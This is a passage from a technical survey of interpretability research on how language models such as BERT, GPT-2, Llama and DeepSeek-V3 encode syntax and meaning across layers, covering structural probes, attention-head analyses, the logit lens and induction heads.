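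The broadest evidence on syntax comes from a review by Graichen and colleagues. It includes 56 probing studies that report where in the model syntax was easiest to decode, and the middle layers are the most common location. Most of these studies report that syntax is encoded more strongly there, but not only there. Papers also differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin, and because the sample is dominated by BERT and its variants, it is weak evidence about causal models.

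A much larger causal model shows a different profile. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as BERT-large. To test syntax, they collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To test meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases. They then measured whether paired sentences have matching neighbours. If the traveler sentence lies closest to another sentence, the fox sentence should lie close to that sentence's partner. The score is 1 when all nearest neighbours match and 0 when the neighbours in the two halves of the pairs are unrelated.

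When the researchers concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens, syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower again only in the last. Meaning thus emerges late, as the pipeline predicts, but syntax remains present throughout. The high early score for syntax doesn't show that the first layers parse sentences, because the pairs share a sequence of tags, and most tags are predictable from the words alone.

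Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of information can be separated. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same tag sequence, which cancels most of the differences in meaning and leaves a direction $S$ for the shared syntax. Subtracting a sentence vector's component along it,

$$X\;\to\;X-\frac{X\cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

removes that information. For meaning they used the average of translations into six languages. The table shows the effect on two probes, each at its best layer:

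| Direction removed | Tag sequence identified | Correct paraphrase among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |

On these probes, syntax and meaning separate almost completely, whichever is removed. The neighbourhood score was more mixed. Removing meaning left syntactic similarity largely intact, but removing syntax significantly lowered the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that some syntactic information, such as where a noun stands relative to the verb, matters for meaning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the second probe, where removing the syntactic direction slightly increased how often paraphrases were found. All the sentences had at most ten words, and the two directions together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in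 the central layers.

### Magnet tokens

Gerald Penn, a coauthor of the 2022 critique, has since returned to the pipeline with a method that needs no probe. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked at the lengths of hidden states as well as their directions. For one token at one layer, they compute the cosine similarity between its vector and every other vector in the text, then fit a linear regression that predicts the vectors' lengths from these similarities. If the fit is good, they call the token a magnet and use the regression's $R^2$ as its strength. Vectors pointing the same way as the token's vector tend to be long if the magnet is attracting and short if it is repelling. The regression shows a correlation, but does not show that the token causes the difference in length.

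In BERT, GPT-2 and three newer causal models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, function words such as "the" were mostly repelling magnets in the early layers. The correlation between magnet strength and word class (function or content) reached 0.8 in those layers and declined with depth. Because a token in a causal model can't use information from later tokens, the researchers fed the causal models each text twice and measured the second copy.

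To find out whether magnets matter for performance, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging and for sentiment, the classification of a text as positive or negative. They then set the vectors of strong magnets to zero at one layer, repelling ones in layers 1 to 3 and attracting ones in layers 10 to 12, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

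| Layer | Tagging, magnets | Tagging, random | Sentiment, magnets | Sentiment, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets are crucial to syntax and late ones to semantics. Layers 2 and 3 support the claim about syntax well, since removing magnets there makes tagging accuracy collapse but hurts sentiment accuracy little more than removing random tokens does. Layer 1 is weaker evidence, because its sentiment accuracy of 61.1% is not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The late layers are harder to interpret. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy is identical whether magnets or random tokens lose their vectors, perhaps because hardly any tokens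 in the tagging model counted as strong magnets. The paper may also have swapped its baselines, since it gives 91.5% for unmodified tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, yet tagging scores 94.9% after the intervention.

One syntactic task and one semantic task are also a narrow basis for a claim about syntax and semantics in general. Function words would matter more to tagging than to sentiment under almost any theory of layers, because tagging needs a label for every word, including "the", while sentiment needs one label for the whole text. Function words do follow a regular pattern across the layers of the newer models, but the causal experiments cover only BERT, so it is unknown whether the newer models rely on that pattern.

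### From features to predictions

Probing for linguistic categories is not the only way to study depth. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output layer to the hidden state after each layer:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the output layer's weight matrix. The result is an estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. It requires no labels and no training, but the output layer fits only the final hidden states, so an early layer may hold useful information in a form that the lens turns into nonsense. The tuned lens, from 2023, addresses this by training a linear map for each layer that converts its hidden states into the form the output layer expects.

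In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used the logit lens and also tested the effect of deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers, without retraining. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Changes to the middle layers did little damage, and swapping two layers did less than deleting one. Across these interventions, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy.

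Lad and colleagues use this and other evidence to propose four stages. In the first, detokenization, attention concentrates on the preceding few tokens and joins the pieces of words and names. The second, feature engineering, builds up information about the context. Earlier work had found that probes improve quickly in this stage, but the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction. The third stage begins about halfway through the model, where many components together raise the probability of plausible next tokens. In the last stage, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the model narrows its prediction. Lad and colleagues stress that the boundaries are fuzzy and several stages can overlap.

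The first two stages resemble the classical pipeline, with local information first and more abstract features later. Lad and colleagues cite earlier studies for the claim that syntax comes before semantics and did not test it themselves, so their work does not independently confirm it. The last two stages have no counterpart in the pipeline, which ends with an analysis of the sentence. A causal model has to produce the next token, and much of the second half of the network appears to serve that purpose.

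The swapping experiment also counts against a strict reading of the pipeline. If each middle layer needed the finished output of the one below, as a parser needs part-of-speech tags, swapping two adjacent layers should do serious harm. The experiment doesn't rule out a looser order across many layers, because a swap moves each layer by only one place. The scores are also averages over ordinary text, where most next tokens can be predicted without a full parse, so a swap could disrupt the analysis of a difficult sentence and barely change the average.

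## Parse trees in the geometry of word vectors

Edge probing tests one relation at a time, whereas a full parse joins all the words of a sentence into a single tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether BERT's hidden states encode whole dependency trees as distances between words.

### From tree distance to vector distance

In a dependency tree, every word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The companion blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link from "was", although five words separate them, while "store" is next to "was" but four links away. A reader who missed this structure would think the store was out of food.

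A full set of distances determines the tree, since the pairs at distance 1 are its links. Hidden states also carry much that has nothing to do with syntax, so Hewitt and Manning did not expect the raw distances between them to match. They looked for a matrix $B$ that keeps only the relevant part of each vector:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two words. Training adjusts $B$ to bring these squared distances close to the tree distances $d_T$ in a corpus that people have parsed:

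$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

where $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$. Dividing by its square, the number of word pairs, stops long sentences from dominating. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence, and BERT's own weights stay fixed.

For a new sentence, the researcher computes the predicted distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the share of links in the correct parse tree that this tree also contains.

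Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, with its own matrix $B$, so that the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ approximates a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The shallower of two linked words is the head.

### Why squared distance suits trees

In "the cat sleeps", "sleeps" is the root, "cat" depends on it, and "the" depends on "cat". Suppose the distance probe places "the" at (0,1), "cat" at (0,0) and "sleeps" at (1,0). The squared distance is 1 from "the" to "cat", 1 from "cat" to "sleeps", and 1² + 1² = 2 from "the" to "sleeps". These equal the tree distances, and the minimum spanning tree consists of the two links of length 1. The ordinary distance from "the" to "sleeps" is √2, or about 1.41, which is less than the tree distance of 2.

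With three words, ordinary distance can still match the tree distances if the words lie on a straight line. This fails for "the black cat sleeps", where "cat" has three neighbours in the tree. "The" and "black" should be 2 apart and each 1 from "cat", so "cat" must lie halfway between them. By the same reasoning, "cat" must lie halfway between "the" and "sleeps". This puts "black" and "sleeps" at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Squared distance works because "black" can go to (0,0,1) in a third dimension, at a squared distance of 2 from both "the" and "sleeps".

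Hewitt and Manning used squared distance because it worked better than plain distance, but they didn't explain why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that squared distance can represent any tree exactly. Their proof starts at the root and places each further word one unit from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all earlier steps. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two words $m$ links apart is then $m$. This takes $n-1$ dimensions for a sentence of $n$ words. Random unit steps would work almost as well, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power of distance below 2, some trees can't be represented exactly.

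The proof shows that this format is possible but doesn't establish that BERT uses it, and the actual fit is loose. In an exact fit, every link would have a squared length of 1, but in BERT-large the average ranges from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Coenen and colleagues read this variation as a sign that BERT's syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks. It could also mean that the probe fits some relations badly.

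They also trained a similar probe for word senses, such as the different meanings of "die", and found signs that its directions are roughly perpendicular to those of the syntax probe. They suggest that a vector holds syntax and meaning in separate subspaces. The evidence that word senses occupy a small subspace is weak, though, because reducing BERT-base's vectors to 128 dimensions with a random matrix gave 69.6% accuracy at identifying senses, close to the 71.2% from the trained probe.

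### What the probe recovered

Hewitt and Manning tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. The correlation in the table compares the ranking of predicted distances with the ranking of true ones:

| | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
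| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Almost half of all links in the parse trees join neighbouring words, so simply linking each word to the next scores 48.9. The untrained LSTM is a fairer comparison because it mixes information between words without having learned how they combine. BERT-large beats it by 22.7 points, a gap that the probe's own training can't explain.

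The trees also occupy few dimensions. Hewitt and Manning limited how many dimensions $B$ could keep and found no gain beyond 64 to 128, out of 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

### Other languages and other trees

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, repeated the experiment on a version of BERT-base that Google trained on 104 languages. They probed eleven of these, and also tested each language with a probe trained only on the other ten. The table gives UUAS:

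| | English | French | Chinese | Average of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 41.5 | 46.4 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| BERT with untrained layers | 57.4 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 52.9 |
| Probe trained on the other languages | 68.9 | 76.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| Probe trained on the same language | 80.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 76.8 |

On average, a probe trained without any parses of a language achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over the baselines on that language, so the model must store syntax in partly the same directions for different languages. Transfer to Chinese was much weaker. Shared word order can't explain all of the transfer, because probes trained on languages that put adjectives before the noun found French adjectives slightly more often when they came after the noun (86%) than before it (84%). Shared word pieces could still explain the transfer between some pairs of languages.

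Chi and colleagues then subtracted the transformed vector of each dependent from that of its head and plotted the differences in two dimensions. The differences formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object, across languages, even though the probe was trained without relation labels. The clusters are therefore better evidence about the model's own categories than a probe trained on those labels would provide. But Chi and colleagues judged the match by eye, and a different plotting method showed no clear pattern.

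Linguists also disagree about what the correct tree is. In "the dog has chased the cat", the Universal Dependencies scheme makes "chased" the root, while a variant that gives more weight to function words makes "has" the root. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees and compared the two schemes in 13 languages. On multilingual BERT, the probes recovered Universal Dependencies trees better, by 3 points at layer 7. Ordinary parsers learned both schemes about equally well, so a difference in how hard they are to learn is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap did not appear in Basque or Turkish. A high UUAS therefore means that BERT's geometry is close to one scheme's trees, but another scheme might fit nearly as well.

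### A parser of the same size

If the aim is to find out how much of a tree is extractable, there may be no need for a special probe. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the same matrix $B$ and the same distance function but trained them with a standard loss for parsing:

$$\ell=\sum_{(i,j)\in t}d_B(w_i,w_j)-\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'}d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

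where $t$ is the correct tree and $t'$ ranges over all possible trees for the sentence. The loss is zero when the correct tree is also the shortest. Unlike the structural probe, the parser doesn't have to get the distances between unlinked words right, as long as linked words are near each other and the rest are far apart.

On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Each method did better on the measure closer to what its training optimised. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively preferred UUAS because it is better understood, and concluded that a good syntactic probe looks much like a traditional parser.

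Chi and colleagues replied that UUAS alone cannot test the structural probe's claim, which concerns the distances between all pairs of words. A space that only separated "near" from "far" could score 100% without containing tree distances. Hewitt and Manning had already said that a more complex probe would parse better, and that theirs tested a deliberately strict hypothesis. The parser's advantage means that the structural probe's UUAS understates how much of the tree is linearly available in BERT, but it doesn't count against the geometric finding.

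### Nonsense sentences

A more serious objection is that the probe might be using meaning. In ordinary text, "dog" is a likely subject of "barks" and "bone" a likely object of "buried", so a probe could predict many links from the kinds of words involved. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* with nonsense sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in parsed English sentences with invented words that had matching endings, which left the correct trees unchanged. They trained the probes on normal text and tested them on the nonsense, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

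The parser-style probe lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average across the three models. On BERT, it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of static word vectors with position information. The structural probe, scored by distance correlation, held up worse. Its lead over a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for the sentence's length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 on BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 on RoBERTa. On GPT-2 it scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a simple chain baseline.

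These results show that the probes had relied partly on meaning. They are weaker evidence about the models because, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out, a probe trained on nonsense might have learned to ignore the misleading cues. The two researchers did not have enough invented words to train one. Invented words are also unlike anything in the models' training text, so the hidden states may have been poorer. Acevedo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by averaging real sentences with unrelated meanings to find a syntactic direction in DeepSeek-V3. But that direction represents a sequence of word classes rather than a tree.

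Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also note that a parse tree without directions or labels contains little information. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and 36 relation labels raises the number to just over a billion.

### Adding the type and direction of links

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same undirected tree. To distinguish them, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added angles to the distances. Their polar probe takes the difference $s=h_i-h_j$ between two linked words and trains $B$ so that links of the same type point the same way, while links of different types are perpendicular. The additional loss is the average over pairs of links of

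$$\left(\cos(Bs,Bs')-\mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\right)^2$$

where the last term is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. To classify a new link, the probe compares it with the average vector for each type. A link that points the opposite way from the average has its head and dependent reversed.

The polar probe scored 95% on a test of whether links of the same type have more similar directions than links of different types. The structural probe scored 74% and the untransformed hidden states 80%, where chance is 50%. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored at chance. The new objective neither raised nor lowered UUAS. Performance peaked at around 128 dimensions, at the upper end of the range that Hewitt and Manning found for undirected trees.

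The experiment also compares BERT directly with two larger causal models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. All three models did best at layer 16, two thirds of the way up BERT-large but halfway up the other two. The labelled attachment score, the share of links with the right words, direction and type, was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. BERT-large has about a twentieth of their parameters, but its hidden states can also draw on later words. BERT's advantage may apply only to whole trees. In a regression on 1,577 accuracy scores from research on many kinds of syntax, Graichen and colleagues found no significant difference between causal and bidirectional models.

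### Long links and intervening nouns

Average accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to accuracy on difficult sentences, because most links in ordinary text are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural and polar probes on the same three models with 80,000 generated sentences. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. The probes also did worse on links deep in the tree. In natural text, they did no better than the raw hidden states on links at a depth of ten.

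A single prepositional phrase could cause structural probes to make errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and most of its parses were wrong on the causal models. The probe did somewhat better on BERT-large. Hewitt's blog post had shown four sentences in which BERT-large kept the subject and verb close despite several intervening nouns, but the larger test shows that those examples are not typical of structural probes in general.

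The probe's errors also differ from those models make when predicting verbs. A model predicts the verb's form more confidently when the intervening noun has the same number as the subject, since both nouns take the same verb form. The probe makes more errors in that case, because the verb agrees with both nouns. This suggests that the tree the probe recovers is not simply the structure the model uses to choose the verb.

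Word predictability made almost no difference, and Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that the probes should work better on nonsense than on long links. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky results. The findings may be compatible, though, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and word class, while an invented word has neither.

The errors have several possible explanations. The probe's training data is heavily weighted towards links between adjacent words, which could teach it to prefer short links. The models might store trees in a curved form that a linear map distorts, or they might not represent the structure accurately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Scoring each grammatical relation separately would help to locate the errors, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) does this for 42 relations.

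Some deviations from the tree appear systematic. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compared sentences with the same tree distance between an embedded subject and its verb. In all 13 models tested, the probe placed the two words closer together in finite clauses (such as "that she left") than in a baseline without such marking, and further apart in infinitival ones. Swapping the activation of the verb that introduces the clause also shifted the distances. The paper explains this with a theory from generative grammar in which clauses are built in separate phases. Even if that theory is wrong, the probe's distances contain information about clauses that its training trees did not specify.

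### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If models use these trees, we might expect those with more accurate trees to do better on grammatical tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, including Manning, who helped invent the structural probe, checked this on 32 models, most of them causal, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and compared the probes' scores with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, the test of minimal pairs.

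The comparison was a linear regression in which each model is one data point:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the model's accuracy on BLiMP, $x_1$ is its syntactic probe score on BLiMP's acceptable sentences, and $x_2$ is its score on a control probe. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the number of points by which accuracy rises for each additional point of syntactic probe score. A model whose hidden states are better in general could do well on both the syntactic probe and BLiMP for reasons unrelated to trees, so the control probe measures something unrelated to sentence structure. It predicts the distance between two words of the same class in GloVe, a set of static word vectors. If $\beta_1$ stays large with the control included, the syntactic probe has predictive value of its own.

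For the structural probe alone, $\beta_1$ was 0.133 (p = 0.117), so the relation was not statistically significant. Adding the control lowered $\beta_1$ to 0.109. A probe that predicts each word's head gave a coefficient of zero. Of BLiMP's grammatical categories, only agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and its antecedent showed a significant relation, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because the control probe also predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, although there is no obvious reason it should.

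They also looked at individual sentences, using four difficult sets of minimal pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, about what one would expect if they were unrelated.

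The result is strong evidence against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, as Agarwal and colleagues sometimes claim. The structural probe's figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation must exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant. Many of the models belong to the same families, which makes the effective sample even smaller. The study also leaves open whether models use tree structure. A model could represent a syntactic link in a form that it can use but a linear probe reads poorly. Only an intervention on the hidden states can test whether the model uses it.

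Two papers also suggest that the relation depends on what is being compared. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and found them generally worse than the models' own probabilities. But on some BLiMP datasets the probes did better in nearly all the models, so a model's hidden states can distinguish sentences that its probabilities do not. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) compared versions of the same model instead of different models. Adding parse-tree information to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B raised UUAS, mainly in the lower and upper layers, and improved BLiMP scores. Since the added information could have improved both separately, this doesn't show that the better trees caused the higher BLiMP scores.

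## What individual attention heads attend to

An attention map links pairs of words, much as a dependency tree does, so researchers can compare the two without training a probe on hidden states. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 144 heads of BERT-base.

### One head, one relation

Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the prediction is the other word that receives the most attention weight from it. In "the cat chased a mouse", a head correctly links "mouse" to "chased" as its direct object if the largest weight from "mouse" goes to "chased". When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they summed the weights going to the pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. They ignored CLS and SEP, the special tokens on which many heads put most of their weight.

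The test data was the Penn Treebank. For comparison, a baseline always guessed the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word, using the best offset for each relation. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation:

| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
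| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads inflates the result slightly, but chance can't explain a gap of 47 points on a corpus this large. The heads for direct objects and determiners do specialize in those relations. The result for subjects is much weaker, although subject-verb agreement is the standard test of a model's grammar. No head came close to parsing whole sentences, as the last row shows.

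Clark and colleagues found that one head in layer 5 did well on coreference. In 65% of cases, the main word of a mention, such as "she", gave its largest attention weight to the main word of an earlier mention of the same person or thing. A rule-based system that compares words, number and gender scored 69%, and choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word scored 52%.

Other heads attended to tokens based on position rather than grammar. On average, four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so broadly that no word received more than about 10%.

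### Combining the heads

If each head covers one relation, a parser needs many of them. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a probe on the attention maps of all the heads together. The probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ is

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144}w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is head $k$'s weight from word $i$ to word $j$, and training adjusts only the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$. This probe attached 61% of words correctly. That is a modest result, since a small network that saw only static word vectors and the distance between the words, and nothing from BERT, scored 58%.

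A second version let $w_k$ and $u_k$ depend on the static vectors of the two words. For "the" and "cat", for example, it could rely mostly on the determiner head. Accuracy rose to 77%. The same probe scored 30% on attention maps from a BERT with untrained layers, so it needed the trained attention maps to reach the higher accuracy.

Clark and colleagues compared the 77% with the 80% that Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered from hidden states, and suggested that the hidden states contain little syntax that the attention maps lack. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the structural probe used a single layer and its score ignores the direction of links. The 77% also came from combining attention with word identity.

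### A check on BERT-large and RoBERTa

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on larger models and a different set of parsed sentences. They counted a link as correct in either direction, which makes their scores somewhat more generous:

| | Direct object (%) | Determiner (%) | Subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 86.4 | 96.3 | 60.7 |
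| RoBERTa-large | 69.3 | 74.4 | 50.2 |
| Fixed offset | 40.5 | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| BERT-large, random weights | 12.9 | 12.6 | 16.8 |

Specialist heads also appear in models other than BERT-base. RoBERTa's syntactic heads were clearly less accurate than BERT's, even though RoBERTa does better on many language tasks, so more accurate syntactic heads don't necessarily make a better model.

Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's weights. The best trees were not substantially better than a chain linking each word to the next, even when the correct root was supplied. Fine-tuning BERT to judge grammaticality changed little. Fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another appeared to improve links between clauses, and accuracy on clausal subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But every score for that relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test set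 had only 27 examples of it and that the fine-tuned model got just four more right.

### Do attention weights explain predictions?

In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against the common practice of reading attention weights as a measure of which words led a model to its answer. They studied text classifiers, mostly LSTMs with one attention layer on top, and found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is left out. For each text, they also searched for very different weights that produced nearly the same prediction. They argued that if many sets of weights fit a prediction, none of them can be the explanation.

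Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

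Their own experiments began by checking whether the classifiers needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight barely changed the score, so these datasets could not settle the question. They then trained a rival model $a$ to match the predictions $\hat y_b$ of the original model $b$ while moving its attention weights $\alpha_a$ away from $\alpha_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

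TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such rivals do exist. On film reviews, one was as accurate as the original with substantially different weights. To find out whether the rival weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows that network's F1 score with weights from various sources:

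| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original weights helped the simpler network and the rival weights were far worse. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that reflect something about which words matter. This doesn't make them a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say the existence of rival weights should make anyone who wants such an account cautious.

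The dispute continued with proposals to correct the weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith found that combining a weight with its gradient better predicts which words can flip a decision when removed. Researchers still cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument in defence of attention. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites it for legal texts and also tests its explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

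Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and that a head tracking direct objects is informative about this even if a particular prediction doesn't depend on it. This answers Jain and Wallace's criticism, but it also means that the results don't show what the heads contribute to BERT's predictions.

### Weighting attention by vector length

A more technical objection applies to BERT directly. An attention head multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the other token's vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the head's output for token $i$ as

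$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. They proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length $\lVert\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$ instead of by $\alpha_{i,j}$. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 1, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 4. The contributions are 0.6 and 1.2, so the word with half the weight contributes twice as much.

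In BERT-base, the large attention weights on SEP mostly went with very short vectors. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so this discounting of common words doesn't show up in an analysis of weights alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model, using sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. Aligning each word with the source word that had the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and using the longest weighted vector instead gave 25.0%. This is good evidence that the corrected measure is closer to what the model does. Kobayashi and colleagues did not recalculate the syntactic results for BERT. The correction may matter less there, because Clark and colleagues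 had excluded the special tokens, and weight and vector length were almost uncorrelated for ordinary words. The length of the weighted vector, like the raw weight, describes only one head's output.

### Induction heads

Mechanistic interpretability researchers start from a model's output and look for the components that produced it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these heads raise the probability of "sat".

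Continuing a repeated phrase such as "cat sat on" takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next, so the vector for "sat" includes the information that "cat" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "cat" that matches the keys of tokens preceded by "cat". "Sat" matches best, so it gets most of the attention weight. The head copies information about "sat" to the current position, which makes "sat" more likely as the next word. Once "sat" is added to the text, the same two steps make "on" more likely.

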